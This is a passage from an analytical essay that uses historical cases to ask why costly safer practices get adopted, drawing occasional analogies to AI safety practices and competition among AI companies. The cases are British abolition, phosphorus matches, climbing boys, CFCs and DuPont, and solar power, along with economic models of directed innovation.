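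Brown similarly told 80,000 Hours that ideals were not enough and that the change had to seem useful to important people. Because slavery was so profitable, Brown considers its abolition "very unlikely" given where the world stood in the eighteenth century, and thinks slavery could have lasted well into the twentieth. Brown admits that nobody can prove this. One supporting claim, that no country abolished slavery independently of British example or force, is too strong. Enslaved people in Saint-Domingue won their own freedom in the revolution that began in 1791, and France abolished slavery in 1794, though not permanently. But Cuba and Brazil kept importing enslaved Africans for decades after Britain had stopped, with no sign that demand was falling.

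The philosopher Julia Hermann gives a different account of moral progress, using abolition as an example. In this account, beliefs and institutions change together, and individual moral insight matters less than changes in the conditions in which people judge their society's practices and act on those judgements. These conditions are social, economic and epistemic (affecting what people can know).

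Brown's history supports a good part of this. The insight that slavery is wrong was old and widespread, but the political setting changed in the 1780s. Knowledge also changed, or at least became harder to avoid. Abolitionists circulated a diagram of the slave ship *Brookes* with 454 people packed into its hold, and Clarkson wrote that it struck viewers with instant horror. Drescher, in a second book discussed in The New York Review of Books, points to widespread literacy and a habit of political activity in British towns, which made mass petitions possible.

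The economic part of Hermann's claim fits less well. If economic conditions mean what was profitable, they favoured keeping the trade for most of the period. If they mean something looser, such as the growth of towns full of literate people with money to spend on causes, they helped, but France also had literate towns and produced no comparable popular movement. Defining "conditions" so broadly also risks counting any event before a change as one. The American Revolution was a condition of abolition in Hermann's sense, but it was also a particular war that might have gone differently or come later, and Brown doubts that abolition would have become a political issue in the same way without it. Conditions may explain why a movement could succeed without making its success likely.

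### The cotton gin

While the British campaign was under way, a new machine made slavery more valuable in the United States. The cotton that grows well across most of the American South has fibres that cling to its seeds, and picking the seeds out by hand took so long that the crop was hardly worth growing. Eli Whitney's cotton gin, patented in 1794, pulled the fibres through narrow slots and left the seeds behind.

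The cotton gin saved labour in cleaning, but it increased the demand for slaves. People still had to plant and pick cotton by hand, and now that the gin could clean whatever they picked, each extra field worker could bring in much more money. Planters bought more slaves and moved west to find more land. By Drescher's figures, the slave-importing states and territories had 204,500 enslaved people in 1810, and the same states, plus Arkansas and Florida, had 697,000 in 1830. The enslaved population of the whole country rose from 1.5 million in 1820 to almost 4 million in 1860. Congress had banned the import of African slaves from 1808, so most of this growth came from births.

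Demand from British mills was a cause as well as the gin, and until the end of the American Civil War slaves grew almost all the cotton those mills used. British industry also helped slave traders. Industrial growth greatly lowered the cost of the manufactured goods that traders exchanged for people on the African coast, according to research by the historian David Eltis summarised in the New York Review of Books. The harpoon cannon affected whaling much as the gin affected slavery, but the gin is a harder case for anyone who expects technology to make cruelty obsolete, because it replaced some of the work that slaves did.

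### Was free labour cheaper?

Many abolitionists promised that free workers would be a technical substitute for slaves, producing the same sugar for less. Economists from Adam Smith onwards had also tended to assume that slavery was inefficient. If free labour had been cheaper, planters would have made more money by freeing their slaves, and persuasion would only have meant pointing this out.

Emancipation tested the promise after 1838, when the forced "apprenticeship" imposed by the 1833 act ended. Freed people could then refuse to work on the planters' terms, and many did. Slave plantations had been profitable partly because of harsh discipline and conditions that free people would not accept at a wage planters could afford. To save the plantations, Britain brought in indentured workers, bound to an employer for a set term. Hundreds of thousands came from India to Trinidad and Guiana, but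 even they could not make the colonies competitive again.

According to Kaufmann and Pape, sugar production in the British West Indies fell by nearly 25% in the thirty-five years after 1807, while production in competing slave economies rose by more than 210%. Britain's share of the world's sugar fell from 55% in 1805 to 15% by 1850. Emancipation explains only part of this decline, because the end of the slave trade had already been shrinking the workforce. Between 1807 and 1834, the enslaved population fell by about 11% in Jamaica and 25% in the newer sugar colonies. Even so, the British colonies exported more sugar than Cuba and Brazil together until Parliament abolished slavery.

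For a time British consumers covered the difference, because import duties kept out foreign slave-grown sugar. This cost them between £5 million and £5.5 million a year from 1835 to 1846. So free labour was a substitute with a large cost gap, at least on sugar plantations. Some of that gap was what the workers had gained. When a freed woman left the cane fields to grow her own food, the planter recorded a loss, and a calculation of k from the producer's side would also count it as a loss.

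### Why persuasion needed a state

Because the substitute cost more, moral conviction could succeed only through a body that could make everyone bear the cost. A planter who freed his slaves on principle would have had to compete with neighbours who kept theirs. Parliament could bind all the planters at once and make taxpayers compensate them, whether or not those taxpayers had signed a petition. The campaigners therefore succeeded without converting most of the planters.

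Public opposition to slavery was less reliable when it depended on what people bought. In 1833, petitions demanding emancipation gathered almost 1.5 million signatures. But when Parliament began to equalise the sugar duties in 1846, and cheap slave-grown sugar came in from Cuba and Brazil, the same public bought it. National sugar consumption soon rose to a billion pounds in weight a year.

Foreign competition was the bigger problem. Slavers could escape British patrols by sailing under the flag of a country that had not agreed to searches. The United States had banned slave imports, but until 1862 it did almost nothing to stop traders from using its flag. Between 1811 and 1850, an average of 525,000 Africans a decade still crossed the Atlantic as slaves. Eltis estimates that British pressure on other countries prevented the shipment of only about 290,000 more, a small number for so much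 effort, though this excludes any long-run effect the campaign had in weakening slavery.

Britain's power over other governments finally closed the trade. Martinez, in *Slave Trade on Trial*, gives much of the credit to treaties and to the international and national courts that enforced them. But Britain obtained many of those treaties with bribes and threats, and in 1845 it authorised its navy to search Brazilian ships without Brazil's consent. Brazil began to enforce its own ban in 1850, after a short naval war with Britain, and Cuba, the last large market, followed under British pressure in 1867. An AI company persuaded to accept a costly safety practice has no such power over its rivals.

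## Why did dangerous matches and child chimney sweeps outlast their replacements?

Free labour was a poor substitute for slavery on sugar plantations because it cost planters much more. Match makers and chimney sweeps, by contrast, had safer methods that worked and cost only a little extra, yet employers in both trades went on harming their workers for decades. Until 1913, American factories made matches with a poison that rotted workers' jaws. British sweeps sent small boys up chimneys until 1875, some seventy years after a London carpenter invented a brush that could do the job.

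### How matches destroyed jaws

The poison in the matches was white phosphorus, which let them light on any rough surface. Workers breathed its fumes and carried particles of it to their mouths on their fingers. Most doctors believed that the particles entered through decayed teeth and caused an inflammation that spread along the jaw and killed the bone, according to a report for the US Bureau of Labor by the labour reformer John B. Andrews (1910). The gums turned purple, the teeth fell out, and the jawbone slowly decomposed into pus that sometimes broke out through the neck. Surgeons often had to remove the entire jaw. One old woman had lived without a lower jaw for twenty years and chewed by pressing food against her upper jaw with her thumb.

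Workers called the disease "phossy jaw". *Phosphorus Necrosis in the Manufacture of Fireworks* (Ward, 1926) reports that it could appear as late as two years after a worker left the factory, which made it easy to overlook. Andrews quickly found records of more than 100 cases, although some American manufacturers claimed that the disease had not existed in a serious form for twenty years. In Sweden, where the records were better, 27 of about 1,100 workers in white phosphorus factories developed it between 1901 and 1905, or roughly one in forty.

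### The price of a safer match

Chemists found two ways to avoid the poison. The first was red phosphorus, discovered in 1845, which manufacturers made by heating white phosphorus in a closed vessel. It was harmless when pure, and they put it on the side of the box to make the safety match. But red phosphorus cost more, and the safety match lit only on its own box, which made it worse for customers who wanted to strike matches on a wall.

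Phosphorus sesquisulphide, which the French state match monopoly adopted in the 1890s, removed that drawback. Matches made with it were not poisonous and would strike anywhere. An American company put thousands of boxes on sale in about 1904, with a printed notice that they contained no phosphorus, meaning the poisonous kind. The company stopped making them, to the regret of one superintendent, because the public knew little about the danger and would not pay extra.

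The company's president put the additional cost at less than 5%. That is small for someone buying a box of matches, but larger for a manufacturer. In 1905, 5% of the value of American match output was about $280,000, a quarter of the industry's wage bill. A firm that took on such a cost alone would have had trouble competing.

The Salvation Army, a Christian church and charity, tried to sell safer matches to people who cared how they were made. It opened a factory in east London in 1891 and called its product "Lights in Darkest England". The Museum of London's *Label & lid* describes an airy building where 100 workers used harmless red phosphorus and earned better wages than other factories paid. The matches cost three times as much as ordinary ones, according to the magazine Peer, and the Army's supporters refused to buy any others.

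There were not enough of these supporters. The factory closed temporarily in 1894, and by the end of that year the Salvation Army's own newspaper was offering readers a cheaper brand, the "Briton". The collectors' history *The Salvation Army match factory* records that in 1899 the factory had room for 300 workers but employed 65. The commercial match company Bryant & May took over the factory in November 1901.

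If safer materials added about 5% to the cost of a match, they cannot explain why the Salvation Army's matches were three times the price. The Army also paid higher wages, refused to employ children and ran a mostly empty factory. Its customers were paying for several reforms at once, which made this a harsher test of their consciences than it needed to be.

Bryant & May stopped using white phosphorus in 1901 (Science Museum Group, *Bryant & May ‘Pearl’ safety matches, London, England, 1890-1940*), well before any British ban. Its women workers had gone on strike in 1888, and White Ribbon argues that the strike and the Salvation Army's campaign together forced other factories to improve. That is plausible, but the French compound had become available only a few years before the firm switched, and the government had just imposed strict and expensive rules on factories that used white phosphorus.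 Switching had therefore become less expensive relative to continuing with white phosphorus, and the firm also had a worse reputation to repair.

### Putting every manufacturer on equal terms

European governments first tried to make white phosphorus safe to handle. They required fans, separate workrooms, dental inspections and mouthwash, and phosphorus poisoning became less common but did not disappear. Finland banned white phosphorus from its match factories in 1872, and Denmark followed in 1874. According to Andrews, neither country had another case in the next thirty-five years.

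Countries that exported many matches were slower to ban white phosphorus matches because they would lose foreign customers to competitors. Belgian manufacturers disliked their country's rules so much that in 1895 they asked for a ban, to take effect as soon as other countries agreed to one. Sweden protected households by banning the sale of white phosphorus matches at home, but it let factories keep making them for export, which left workers in danger.

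At a conference in Berne in 1906, France, Germany, Italy, Denmark, Switzerland, the Netherlands and Luxembourg agreed by treaty to prohibit the manufacture, import and sale of white phosphorus matches. Ward calls white phosphorus the first industrial poison subject to international legislation, decades before governments made similar agreements on chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Britain passed its own ban in December 1908, effective 1 January 1910, and joined the treaty.

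In the United States, the Diamond Match Company held the patent on sesquisulphide matches. Andrews reports that the company promised in writing to let every manufacturer use the patent on equal terms if the law prohibited white phosphorus. Two other large manufacturers said they would gladly obey a uniform law. President Taft publicly asked for the patent's release, and Diamond gave up its rights on 28 January 1911. The release mattered because a ban that left the patent in force would have made Diamond's rivals dependent on it and given them a strong reason to oppose the bill.

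In April 1912 Congress passed a law that taxed white phosphorus matches at two cents per hundred from 1 July 1913 and barred their import and export. A tax had already worked in Russia, which began taxing these matches in 1892 and doubled the rate in 1905. A year later, only one Russian match in fifty contained white phosphorus. The American tax was far larger than needed to cancel white phosphorus's 5% cost advantage. Two cents is 5% of 40 cents, and a hundred matches cost far less than that to make. American manufacturers stopped making white phosphorus matches.

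### Could a brush sweep a crooked chimney?

Many British flues measured only nine inches by fourteen. A climbing boy pressed his knees and elbows against the sides to climb, which tore the skin until it hardened. Henry Mayhew's *London Labour and the London Poor, volume 2* (1851) collected evidence that some children began at four or five, and that sweeps forced reluctant ones up by lighting straw beneath them or sticking pins in their feet. Boys suffocated in soot or burned in hot flues. In 1813 eight-year-old Thomas Pitt called up from a brewery chimney, "I cannot come up, master; I must die here." Those who grew up often developed a cancer of the scrotum that surgeons attributed to soot.

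George Smart, a timber merchant and carpenter, invented his "scandiscope" in 1803. *Chim-Chim-Cher-ee*, by the historian Anton Howes in Capitalism's Cradle, describes how it worked. The operator stood at the fireplace and pushed a brush up the flue on hollow wooden rods, each two and a half feet long, which slotted together and had a cord running through them. When the brush reached the top, the operator pulled the cord to open it, then drew it down with the soot. By 1805 Smart had cleaned 378 flues with the device and won a gold medal from the Society of Arts.

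Campaigners had meanwhile founded the Society for Superseding the Necessity of Climbing Boys, and at first they expected sweeps to adopt the brush immediately. Opponents said it would not go round corners. In 1817, master sweeps in Bristol published drawings of local flues and chimney pots that they thought no machine could clean. In 1828, a London master conceded that an improved brush worked in straight chimneys but said none would get past an obstruction.

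Objections to the early machines had some merit. The RSA's *Premiums for chimney brushes* says Smart's brush worked on "all but the bendiest of flues", and campaigners in Sheffield found it awkward to use and liable to break. The most useful independent estimate comes from the Board of Works, which looked after government buildings. The historian Niels van Manen (2010), in *The Climbing Boy Campaigns in Britain, c. 1770-1840*, reports that the Board concluded in 1819 that machines could safely sweep 99 flues out of 100. The Board still thought a complete ban on climbing would put London at risk, presumably of fire, and both sides quoted its findings.

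In 1828 the builder Joseph Glass introduced a better brush with flexible cane rods. *The Twenty-First Report of the Society for Superseding Climbing Boys* (1837) claimed that in skilled hands it would fail in fewer than one chimney in a thousand. The society's London agents had swept 22,193 chimneys in the previous year and fitted small access doors to 13 awkward ones, at an average cost of 14s 7½d each. These are the campaign's own figures, and people with very crooked flues may not have called in the agents. But an experiment at the Bank of England in December 1836 also favoured the brush. Boys brought down another 19 quarts of soot from six chimneys that the brush had just swept, while the brush brought down another 41½ quarts from five that boys had just swept. By 1837 most of the City's fire insurance offices, which would have had to pay if a badly swept chimney caught fire, had agreed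 to employ the agents.

The brush could probably clean about 99% of chimneys from the start, and nearly all of them after 1828 if owners paid for a few small doors.

### Why the sweeps kept their boys

Mayhew's figures for the London trade before 1817 give a rough idea of how much more a man cost than a boy. A boy's food, lodging and clothes cost his master about 4s 6d a week, while even the cheapest journeymen, adult sweeps employed by a master, cost about 10s. A boy swept about 24 chimneys a week, so a man who swept the same number with a brush would cost the master an extra 2¾d per chimney, compared with an average charge of 10d. Replacing all 500 of London's boys would have cost the masters about £7,150 a year, more than a quarter of the profit Mayhew calculates for them. The real gap was probably smaller, because journeymen already went out with many of the boys. The machine itself was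 a minor expense. In 1837 Glass sold a forty-foot model for £3 10s, which a sweep could earn from 84 chimneys at 10d each.

A few pence per chimney mattered a great deal to the sweep, though it would hardly have troubled most householders. Campaigners also thought that sweeps disliked the machine because it cleaned so well that customers would need a sweep less often. In the adoption condition, this would make b negative, because the better product would have reduced the producer's sales. Laziness was another reason. A sweep dying of cancer replied "You have just hit it, sir" when a visitor suggested that masters would rather gossip with the servants while a child did the work.

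Householders could have insisted on the brush, but some worried about fire or the cost of altering their flues, and others felt sorry for the local sweep, who might lose his living to a bricklayer with a machine. Van Manen follows attempts to introduce the brush in 25 places in 1828 and 1829. Campaigners worked successfully with established sweeps in nine. In seven, sweeps misused the machines, and the campaigners gave the machines to outsiders. In four, pressure from sweeps and householders forced the campaigners to transfer the machines from outsiders to the established sweeps. Outsiders built a successful business in only five.

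Customers also could not easily tell what they were buying. The wife of the Mayor of Bath found that sweeps who owned machines and said they had stopped using boys mostly still sent boys up chimneys.

### Four Acts that failed and one that worked

Parliament set a minimum age of eight for apprentice sweeps in 1788. The House of Lords removed a clause that would have required master sweeps to hold licences, and Mayhew found that sweeps freely broke the rest of the Act. The Act did not cover a master's own children, and nobody checked an apprentice's age beyond asking the parents or the parish. A bill to license London's sweeps passed the Commons in 1804 but failed in the Lords, apparently because some peers objected to interfering with trade.

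Further Acts in 1834, 1840 and 1864 also failed to end the practice. They may have had more effect in London, where Mayhew reported in 1851 that climbing had almost disappeared, apart from occasional work by a few very small men. Howes thinks machines swept most of the city's chimneys by then. But government commissioners appointed in 1862 found several thousand children between five and fourteen still working for sweeps across the country.

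George Brewster, aged eleven, died in 1875 after his master sent him up a chimney at Fulbourn Hospital near Cambridge. The Chimney Sweepers Act of that August required sweeps to hold licences, which the Lords had rejected in 1788, and gave the police a duty to enforce the law, as the London Museum's *Chimney sweeps’ soot-stained past* explains. The brush that could replace boys was not new by then, and the main change was in the penalties a sweep could expect. A master who used boys could now lose the right to work, and the police had to investigate even if nobody complained.

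### Harm that never reached the people choosing

Both trades show that the adoption condition, k ≤ b + p + w, leaves out h, the harm that each match or swept chimney does to workers. The country as a whole gains from the safer method whenever k is less than h, but h affects the producer's choice only through customers, penalties or conscience. When those three influences are all close to zero, a cost gap of 1 can indefinitely sustain a practice that does 100 of harm, because the passage of time alone doesn't change any term in the condition. A small safety tax could hold back a safer practice in AI for the same reason, although AI companies work on a much shorter timescale.

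American match manufacturers faced few consequences for the harm to their workers. The workers changed jobs often and were afraid to talk to investigators, and some employers never told them about the danger. Workers who were harmed could rarely get compensation. Ward describes a man who developed the disease in a phosphorus plant and lost his claim in 1917 because the law covered injuries but not occupational diseases. The official who refused the claim noted that the man now earned $16.80 a week in another job, up from $14.80. Climbing boys had even less power, since many came from workhouses or from parents who had in effect sold them.

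France is the best comparison. Its match industry was a state monopoly, so the government had to compensate its own sick workers, and officials noticed that these payments were consuming the profits. They had experts look for a substitute, adopted sesquisulphide and banned white phosphorus in 1897. The monopoly also had no rivals to undercut it, so compensation may not fully explain the change.

The American match tax did not cover fireworks, and in 1925 three factories were still using white phosphorus in small fireworks such as the "spit devil". Only 71 employees worked with it at the time, but Ward found 14 past and present cases of phossy jaw at these factories, two of them fatal. One manufacturer told the government that it wanted to stop but felt compelled to continue until its competitors did.

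The fireworks also looked like sweets, and children ate them. In January 1924 a large distributor refused to handle them after two toddlers died in Florida. By the end of March two more had died in Louisiana, which banned the sale of the fireworks later that year. No state had banned them to protect the women who made them. In January 1926 the manufacturers' association voted to support the Department of Labor's efforts to remove white phosphorus from the whole industry. Removing it everywhere would have put all three firms on equal terms.

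## Which came first with CFCs and fossil fuels, the substitute or the rule?

The fireworks makers who backed a general end to white phosphorus in 1926 had no better product ready. Sixty years later, the American chemical company DuPont backed worldwide limits on chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), a family of chemicals that destroy the ozone that shields the earth's surface from ultraviolet light. DuPont was the largest maker of CFCs but, unlike the fireworks makers, it expected to have something better to sell.

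An article in Dialogue Earth argues that technology made political agreement on CFCs possible, because DuPont's business opportunity "existed solely because of technological substitutes for CFCs". But the economist Dugoua (2025), in *Induced innovation and international environmental agreements*, finds that the Montreal Protocol increased science and innovation on the alternatives, and disputes the common story that they were ready beforehand.

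### From spray cans to Montreal

General Motors' laboratories discovered CFCs in the 1920s, and DuPont sold them as Freon. They were cheap and non-toxic, so manufacturers used them in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam, and for cleaning electronics. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) traces DuPont's conduct from 1974, when the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs drift up to the stratosphere and release chlorine there. Chlorine acts as a catalyst and isn't used up in the reaction, so a single atom can destroy many ozone molecules.

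DuPont and other producers put $3–5 million into research and asked Congress to wait two or three years for the results. *Du Pont*, a case study by campaigners, quotes a June 1975 newspaper advertisement in which the company promised to stop production if "reputable evidence" showed a danger to health. About two weeks later, a trade magazine quoted the company's chairman calling the theory that CFCs deplete ozone "a load of rubbish".

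Shoppers turned against CFCs before the government did. In 1975 Johnson Wax announced that it would remove CFCs from its spray cans, and other consumer brands followed, which put up to a quarter of DuPont's CFC business at risk. The United States banned non-essential aerosol uses in 1978. This left American producers with excess factory capacity, and the inflation-adjusted price of CFCs stayed flat for more than a decade. European governments rejected a ban, so European producers kept selling, and American firms lost an estimated 20% of the world market.

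CFCs were harder to replace in refrigerators than in spray cans. By the late 1970s DuPont's chemists had found several substitutes, but all were too toxic or too expensive. According to Dialogue Earth, the company identified the most important one, HFC-134a, in 1976 and patented a way to make it in 1980. The National Academy of Sciences then cut its forecast of ozone loss from 10–15% to 2–4%, and the Reagan administration had little interest in new rules. With less pressure to replace CFCs, DuPont stopped funding the research. Richard Heckert, who later became DuPont's chairman, wrote that the substitutes "could never hope to compete because they were more expensive". The American match company had withdrawn its non-poisonous matches for much the same reason.

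One legal threat remained. In 1980, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had formally found that CFCs from refrigeration and air conditioning were dangerous, which obliged it to act. When it did nothing, the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, sued and won a settlement requiring a decision by 1986, according to the group's *Clean Air Warrior*.

In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Researchers had expected slow thinning and couldn't yet say whether CFCs had caused the hole, but it frightened people in a way that a declining trend never had. In June 1986 two DuPont scientists, Joe Steed and Mac McFarland, ran atmospheric models that assumed CFC production would keep growing and found significant ozone loss in almost every scenario. Steed also believed that strict American regulation was inevitable unless the industry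 acted decisively to prevent it. DuPont endorsed international limits that September and resumed work on substitutes.

In the Montreal Protocol of September 1987, governments agreed to halve CFC production by the end of the century. DuPont supported the agreement but maintained that the science justified a limit, not an immediate cut. In March 1988, a scientific panel reported that ozone over the northern hemisphere had already fallen by 1.7–3%, and by up to 6% in winter. Within a week, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. Governments agreed to a complete phase-out in London in 1990.

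### What DuPont stood to gain

A DuPont official told Congress that nobody discussed the financial effect of the decision during that week in 1988. That may well be true, but Maxwell and Briscoe show that the company had already considered the finances in 1986.

CFCs had become a poor business, with large discounts for big customers. DuPont expected the substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much. Each needed difficult chemistry and plants costing hundreds of millions of dollars, which would keep out most rivals and keep margins high. But nobody would pay those prices while CFCs were on sale, so the profits depended on governments taking CFCs off the market. The limits had to be international, because DuPont had already seen the effects of a ban that applied only to Americans.

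The company was not risking much. CFCs made up 3% of its sales, according to a source quoted in the forum essay *What does it take to ban a thing?*. Its customers could also bear the higher price, because CFCs were a small part of the cost of their products. If a $500 refrigerator contains $1 of CFCs, a tenfold price increase adds $9, or less than 2%. The refrigerator makers feared having to scrap existing equipment, but a gradual transition removed most of that risk.

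The 1986 decision was a bet, and it brought in less profit than expected. Electronics firms, which had been DuPont's most profitable remaining CFC customers, switched to water-based cleaning or redesigned their processes so that circuit boards needed no cleaning. Congress taxed the windfall from scarce CFCs and set an eventual ban on the most widely used of the substitutes then in production.

The sign of DuPont's cost gap in the adoption condition depended on the law. Selling the safer chemical without a treaty meant losing customers to any company that still made CFCs, but under a treaty DuPont could expect higher margins than it had made on CFCs.

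### So which was it?

A candidate chemical to replace CFCs was found in 1976 and a process was patented in 1980, but the work was then neglected for several years. A credible threat of regulation came in 1986 and a treaty in 1987, and only then was there heavy investment in production. *What does it take to ban a thing?* quotes a claim that American business opposed a ban until DuPont had successfully developed its alternatives. That claim gets the timing slightly wrong, because in 1986 the industry conceded only that substitutes could be ready within about five years. Maxwell and Briscoe describe only limited progress at DuPont by then, although European producers suspected it of a secret breakthrough.

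Dugoua's finding fits this sequence better than the claim that technology came first, but the early chemistry still mattered. A government that bans refrigerants with no idea what will replace them threatens people's food supply, and DuPont could not have promised a replacement within five years if its chemists had been starting from nothing.

Costs then turned out lower than feared. Ten case studies in the World Resources Institute's *Ozone Protection in the United States* describe many industries that gave up CFCs faster, more cheaply or with greater environmental benefits than expected. Edward Parson's history *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003) gives much of the credit to the protocol's panels of industry engineers, who reported which uses had workable alternatives and so let governments tighten the limits safely. Scott Barrett's *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) stresses the treaty's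 restrictions on trade with countries that stayed out, which made staying out expensive.

Persuasion had an early, indirect effect. Shoppers and brands abandoned CFC spray cans in 1975, which ruined DuPont's margins on CFCs, although the company fought them and was not persuaded. Eleven years later, DuPont therefore had much less to lose by giving up the product.

### The replacement needed replacing

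HFC-134a contains no chlorine and does not deplete ozone, but over a century it warms the climate about 1,400 times as much as the same mass of carbon dioxide. CFC-12, which it replaced in car air conditioners, has roughly seven times the warming effect of HFC-134a, so the switch helped the climate as well as the ozone layer. But use of HFCs (hydrofluorocarbons, the group that includes HFC-134a) was growing fast, and in 2016 governments meeting in Kigali, Rwanda, amended the protocol to cut them by more than 80% over about three decades.

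The United States moved slowly on this. According to JD Supra, the EPA had long listed HFCs as safe substitutes. It moved some of them to its prohibited list in 2015, but an appeals court rejected the change. In December 2020 Congress gave the agency clear authority to cut HFCs, with manufacturers' support. Courthouse News reported that the manufacturers' trade group had joined 35 other industry and environmental organisations in petitioning for the cut.

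By then the manufacturers had another generation of chemicals to sell. The Intercept (2018) reported on a May 2017 meeting between the head of the EPA and Chemours, the company that inherited DuPont's refrigerants. Its report drew on EPA records released after a Freedom of Information Act request by the environmental group Sierra Club. Chemours had invested hundreds of millions of dollars in new coolants called HFOs, and it wanted the agency's help in promoting them and holding off options that were better for the environment. A company that profits from a substitute has reason to support replacing the old product, but it also has reason to oppose a better substitute.

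### Who paid for expensive solar panels?

Solar power, which the Transluce essay on AI oversight uses as its model, had no equivalent of DuPont's 1986 decision. It became cheap gradually, over half a century, while various buyers paid more for it than the alternatives cost.

The usual description of such a decline is *Wright's law*, after the engineer Theodore Wright, who in 1936 noticed a steady pattern in the cost of building aeroplanes. It states that

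cost = a·x^(−b)

where x is the number of units that manufacturers have ever produced, a is the cost of the first one, and b measures how fast costs fall. Each doubling of x multiplies the cost by 2^(−b). Solar modules have become about 20% cheaper with each doubling, so b is about 0.32, since 2^(−0.32) is 0.80. By Our World in Data's figures, a watt of solar capacity cost $106 in 1976 and $0.38 in 2019, after inflation.

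Suppose the dirty product costs 40 per unit. The first unit of the clean product costs 100, and the cost falls by 20% each time the total number produced doubles, so the second unit costs 80 and the fourth 64. The eighteenth is the first to cost less than 40. Buyers of the first seventeen pay about 250 more than they would have paid for the dirty product. The hundredth unit costs only 23, and after about fifty units the savings have covered the early losses. But those savings go mostly to people who didn't bear the losses, so nobody has a commercial reason to go first.

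A few early customers bought solar panels because they had no cheaper source of power. Satellites needed them from 1958, and so did remote beacons and offshore platforms, where a cable or a supply of batteries would have cost even more. After that, governments paid. The United States and Japan funded research after the oil shock of 1973 because they wanted to import less oil, and Japan began subsidising solar panels on household roofs in 1994. Germany went furthest, with a law in 2000 that guaranteed solar producers 99 pfennigs (about 51 euro cents) a kilowatt-hour for twenty years, many times the wholesale price of electricity. Customers paid for this through a charge on their electricity bills. The governing coalition then included the Green Party, which had grown partly out of the movement against nuclear power. Chinese manufacturers, with cheap credit and help from local governments,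 expanded to supply the German market and brought costs down further.

Moral persuasion was therefore only part of the reason, alongside oil security and the hope of industrial jobs. Wright's law also doesn't prove that the purchases caused the fall in cost. Lower prices bring in more buyers, so causation runs both ways. Solar manufacturers also borrowed a good deal from computer chip makers.

The International Renewable Energy Agency estimated that electricity from new large solar plants cost an average of 4.3 US cents a kilowatt-hour in 2024, about 90% less than in 2010 and 41% less than the cheapest new fossil-fuel alternative.

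Richard York asked whether petroleum replaced whale oil or was merely added to it, and the same question applies to solar power and fossil fuels. His 2012 study of most of the world's countries over fifty years found that each unit of non-fossil energy displaced less than a quarter of a unit of fossil energy. For electricity, it displaced less than a tenth.

Those estimates cover decades when the alternatives were mostly dams and nuclear plants. Displacement appears to have been higher recently. According to the research group Ember, solar and wind generation grew by 403 terawatt-hours in the first half of 2025 compared with a year earlier, while world electricity demand grew by 369 and fossil generation fell by 27. Dividing 27 by 403 gives a displacement of 0.07, about as low as York's, but that calculation leaves out growth in demand, as the first estimate for whale oil did. If demand would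 have grown just as much without the new panels and turbines, power companies would have had to burn more fuel to meet nearly all of it, and displacement was close to 1. The true figure is probably somewhat lower, since cheap electricity encourages people to use more.

Electricity is also the easy part. Fossil fuels still supplied more than four-fifths of the world's energy in 2024.

### Why research follows the leader

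DuPont dropped its research on CFC substitutes when the market for them vanished, and oil companies and engine makers have usually improved what they already sell. *The Environment and Directed Technical Change* (Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues, 2012) explains this with a model in which scientists choose whether to work on clean or dirty technology.

The economy in the model makes its output Y from a clean input Yc and a dirty input Yd:

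Y = (Yc^((ε−1)/ε) + Yd^((ε−1)/ε))^(ε/(ε−1))

The important number is ε, the *elasticity of substitution*, which measures how readily producers swap one input for the other when prices change. If the clean input becomes 10% cheaper relative to the dirty one, the ratio of clean to dirty input used rises by about 37% when ε is 3 and nearly triples when ε is 10.

Scientists go where an invention will earn most. A higher price for an input makes inventions in that sector more valuable, and this favours whichever sector is behind. A larger market favours the sector that is ahead. So does the stock of existing knowledge, because each invention improves on the last one. When ε is above 1, the advantages of being ahead win. Leaving out a small correction, and assuming research is equally likely to succeed in both sectors, the profit from clean research relative to dirty research is

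(Ac / Ad)^((1−α)(ε−1))

where Ac and Ad are the productivity of clean and dirty technology, and α is the share of income that goes to machines, which Acemoglu and colleagues set at one-third. If clean technology is half as productive and ε is 3, a clean invention earns about 40% as much as a dirty one. Scientists therefore all work on dirty technology, which widens the gap, and next year the clean invention looks worse still. Without intervention the model always ends in environmental disaster.

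A subsidy can reverse this. In the example, it would have to raise the rewards of clean research about two and a half times. While the subsidy lasts, clean technology improves and dirty technology stands still. At the assumed rate of 2% a year, clean technology would close a twofold gap in about thirty-five years. After that, the government can stop paying the subsidy because scientists will choose clean research for the money without it.

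Whether the subsidy can safely end depends on ε, which measures how easily clean inputs can replace dirty ones. With α at one-third, temporary support is enough if ε is at least 1.5 and the environment starts in good enough condition. If ε is between 1 and 1.5, clean growth keeps raising demand for the dirty input, so the government has to intervene permanently. If ε is below 1, the economy needs both inputs together, and only an end to growth prevents the disaster.

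Acemoglu and colleagues tried two values of ε, with two rates for discounting the future, and worked out the best policy for each. They did not estimate ε for energy.

| Elasticity (ε) | Discount rate a year | When research turns clean | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% or 1.5% | Immediately | Clean inputs reach 90% of production in 30 years |
| 3 | 0.1% | Immediately | Clean inputs take over 100 years to reach 90% |
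| 3 | 1.5% | Around year 50 | Temperatures rise for about 300 years, almost to the disaster level |

Delay does harm in this model because the dirty technology keeps improving in the meantime. When the two sectors progress equally fast, each year of delay adds about a year to the time the clean technology needs to catch up. With ε at 10 and the lower discount rate, delaying the best policy by ten years does as much harm as a permanent 8.5% cut in consumption.

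The best policy combines a tax on pollution with a subsidy for clean research. A government that uses only the tax has to set it much higher, in one case forty times higher at the start, because the tax has to redirect research as well as cut emissions.

The optimistic cases depend on clean energy doing the same job as fossil fuels. Acemoglu and colleagues expect a high elasticity of substitution between the two, provided that people can store and transport renewable power efficiently. Solar panels without batteries can't replace a gas plant at night, so storage may determine whether support for clean power can ever end.

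### Customers who care

Nobody in that model chooses a product on principle. *Environmental Preferences and Technological Choices* (Aghion, Bénabou and colleagues, 2023) adds customers who dislike causing pollution and examines how they affect what car companies invent.

Two firms in their model sell equally clean cars, and one of them gets a chance to develop a car that pollutes γ times less. Customers' concern has strength δ, so they will pay up to γ^δ times as much for it. Competition, Δ, runs from 0.5, where two equal firms collude perfectly, to 1, where they compete away all their profit. As a share of what customers spend, the gain from inventing the cleaner car is

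Δ(1 − γ^(−δ))

Suppose the new car pollutes half as much and δ is 0.5, so customers will pay up to 41% more for it. The invention is then worth about 15% of their spending to a firm in a market with little competition and 29% to a firm in a fiercely competitive one, where a firm earns nothing if it stays level with its rival. If customers don't care about pollution, δ is zero and the firm gains nothing from the invention, however strong the competition.

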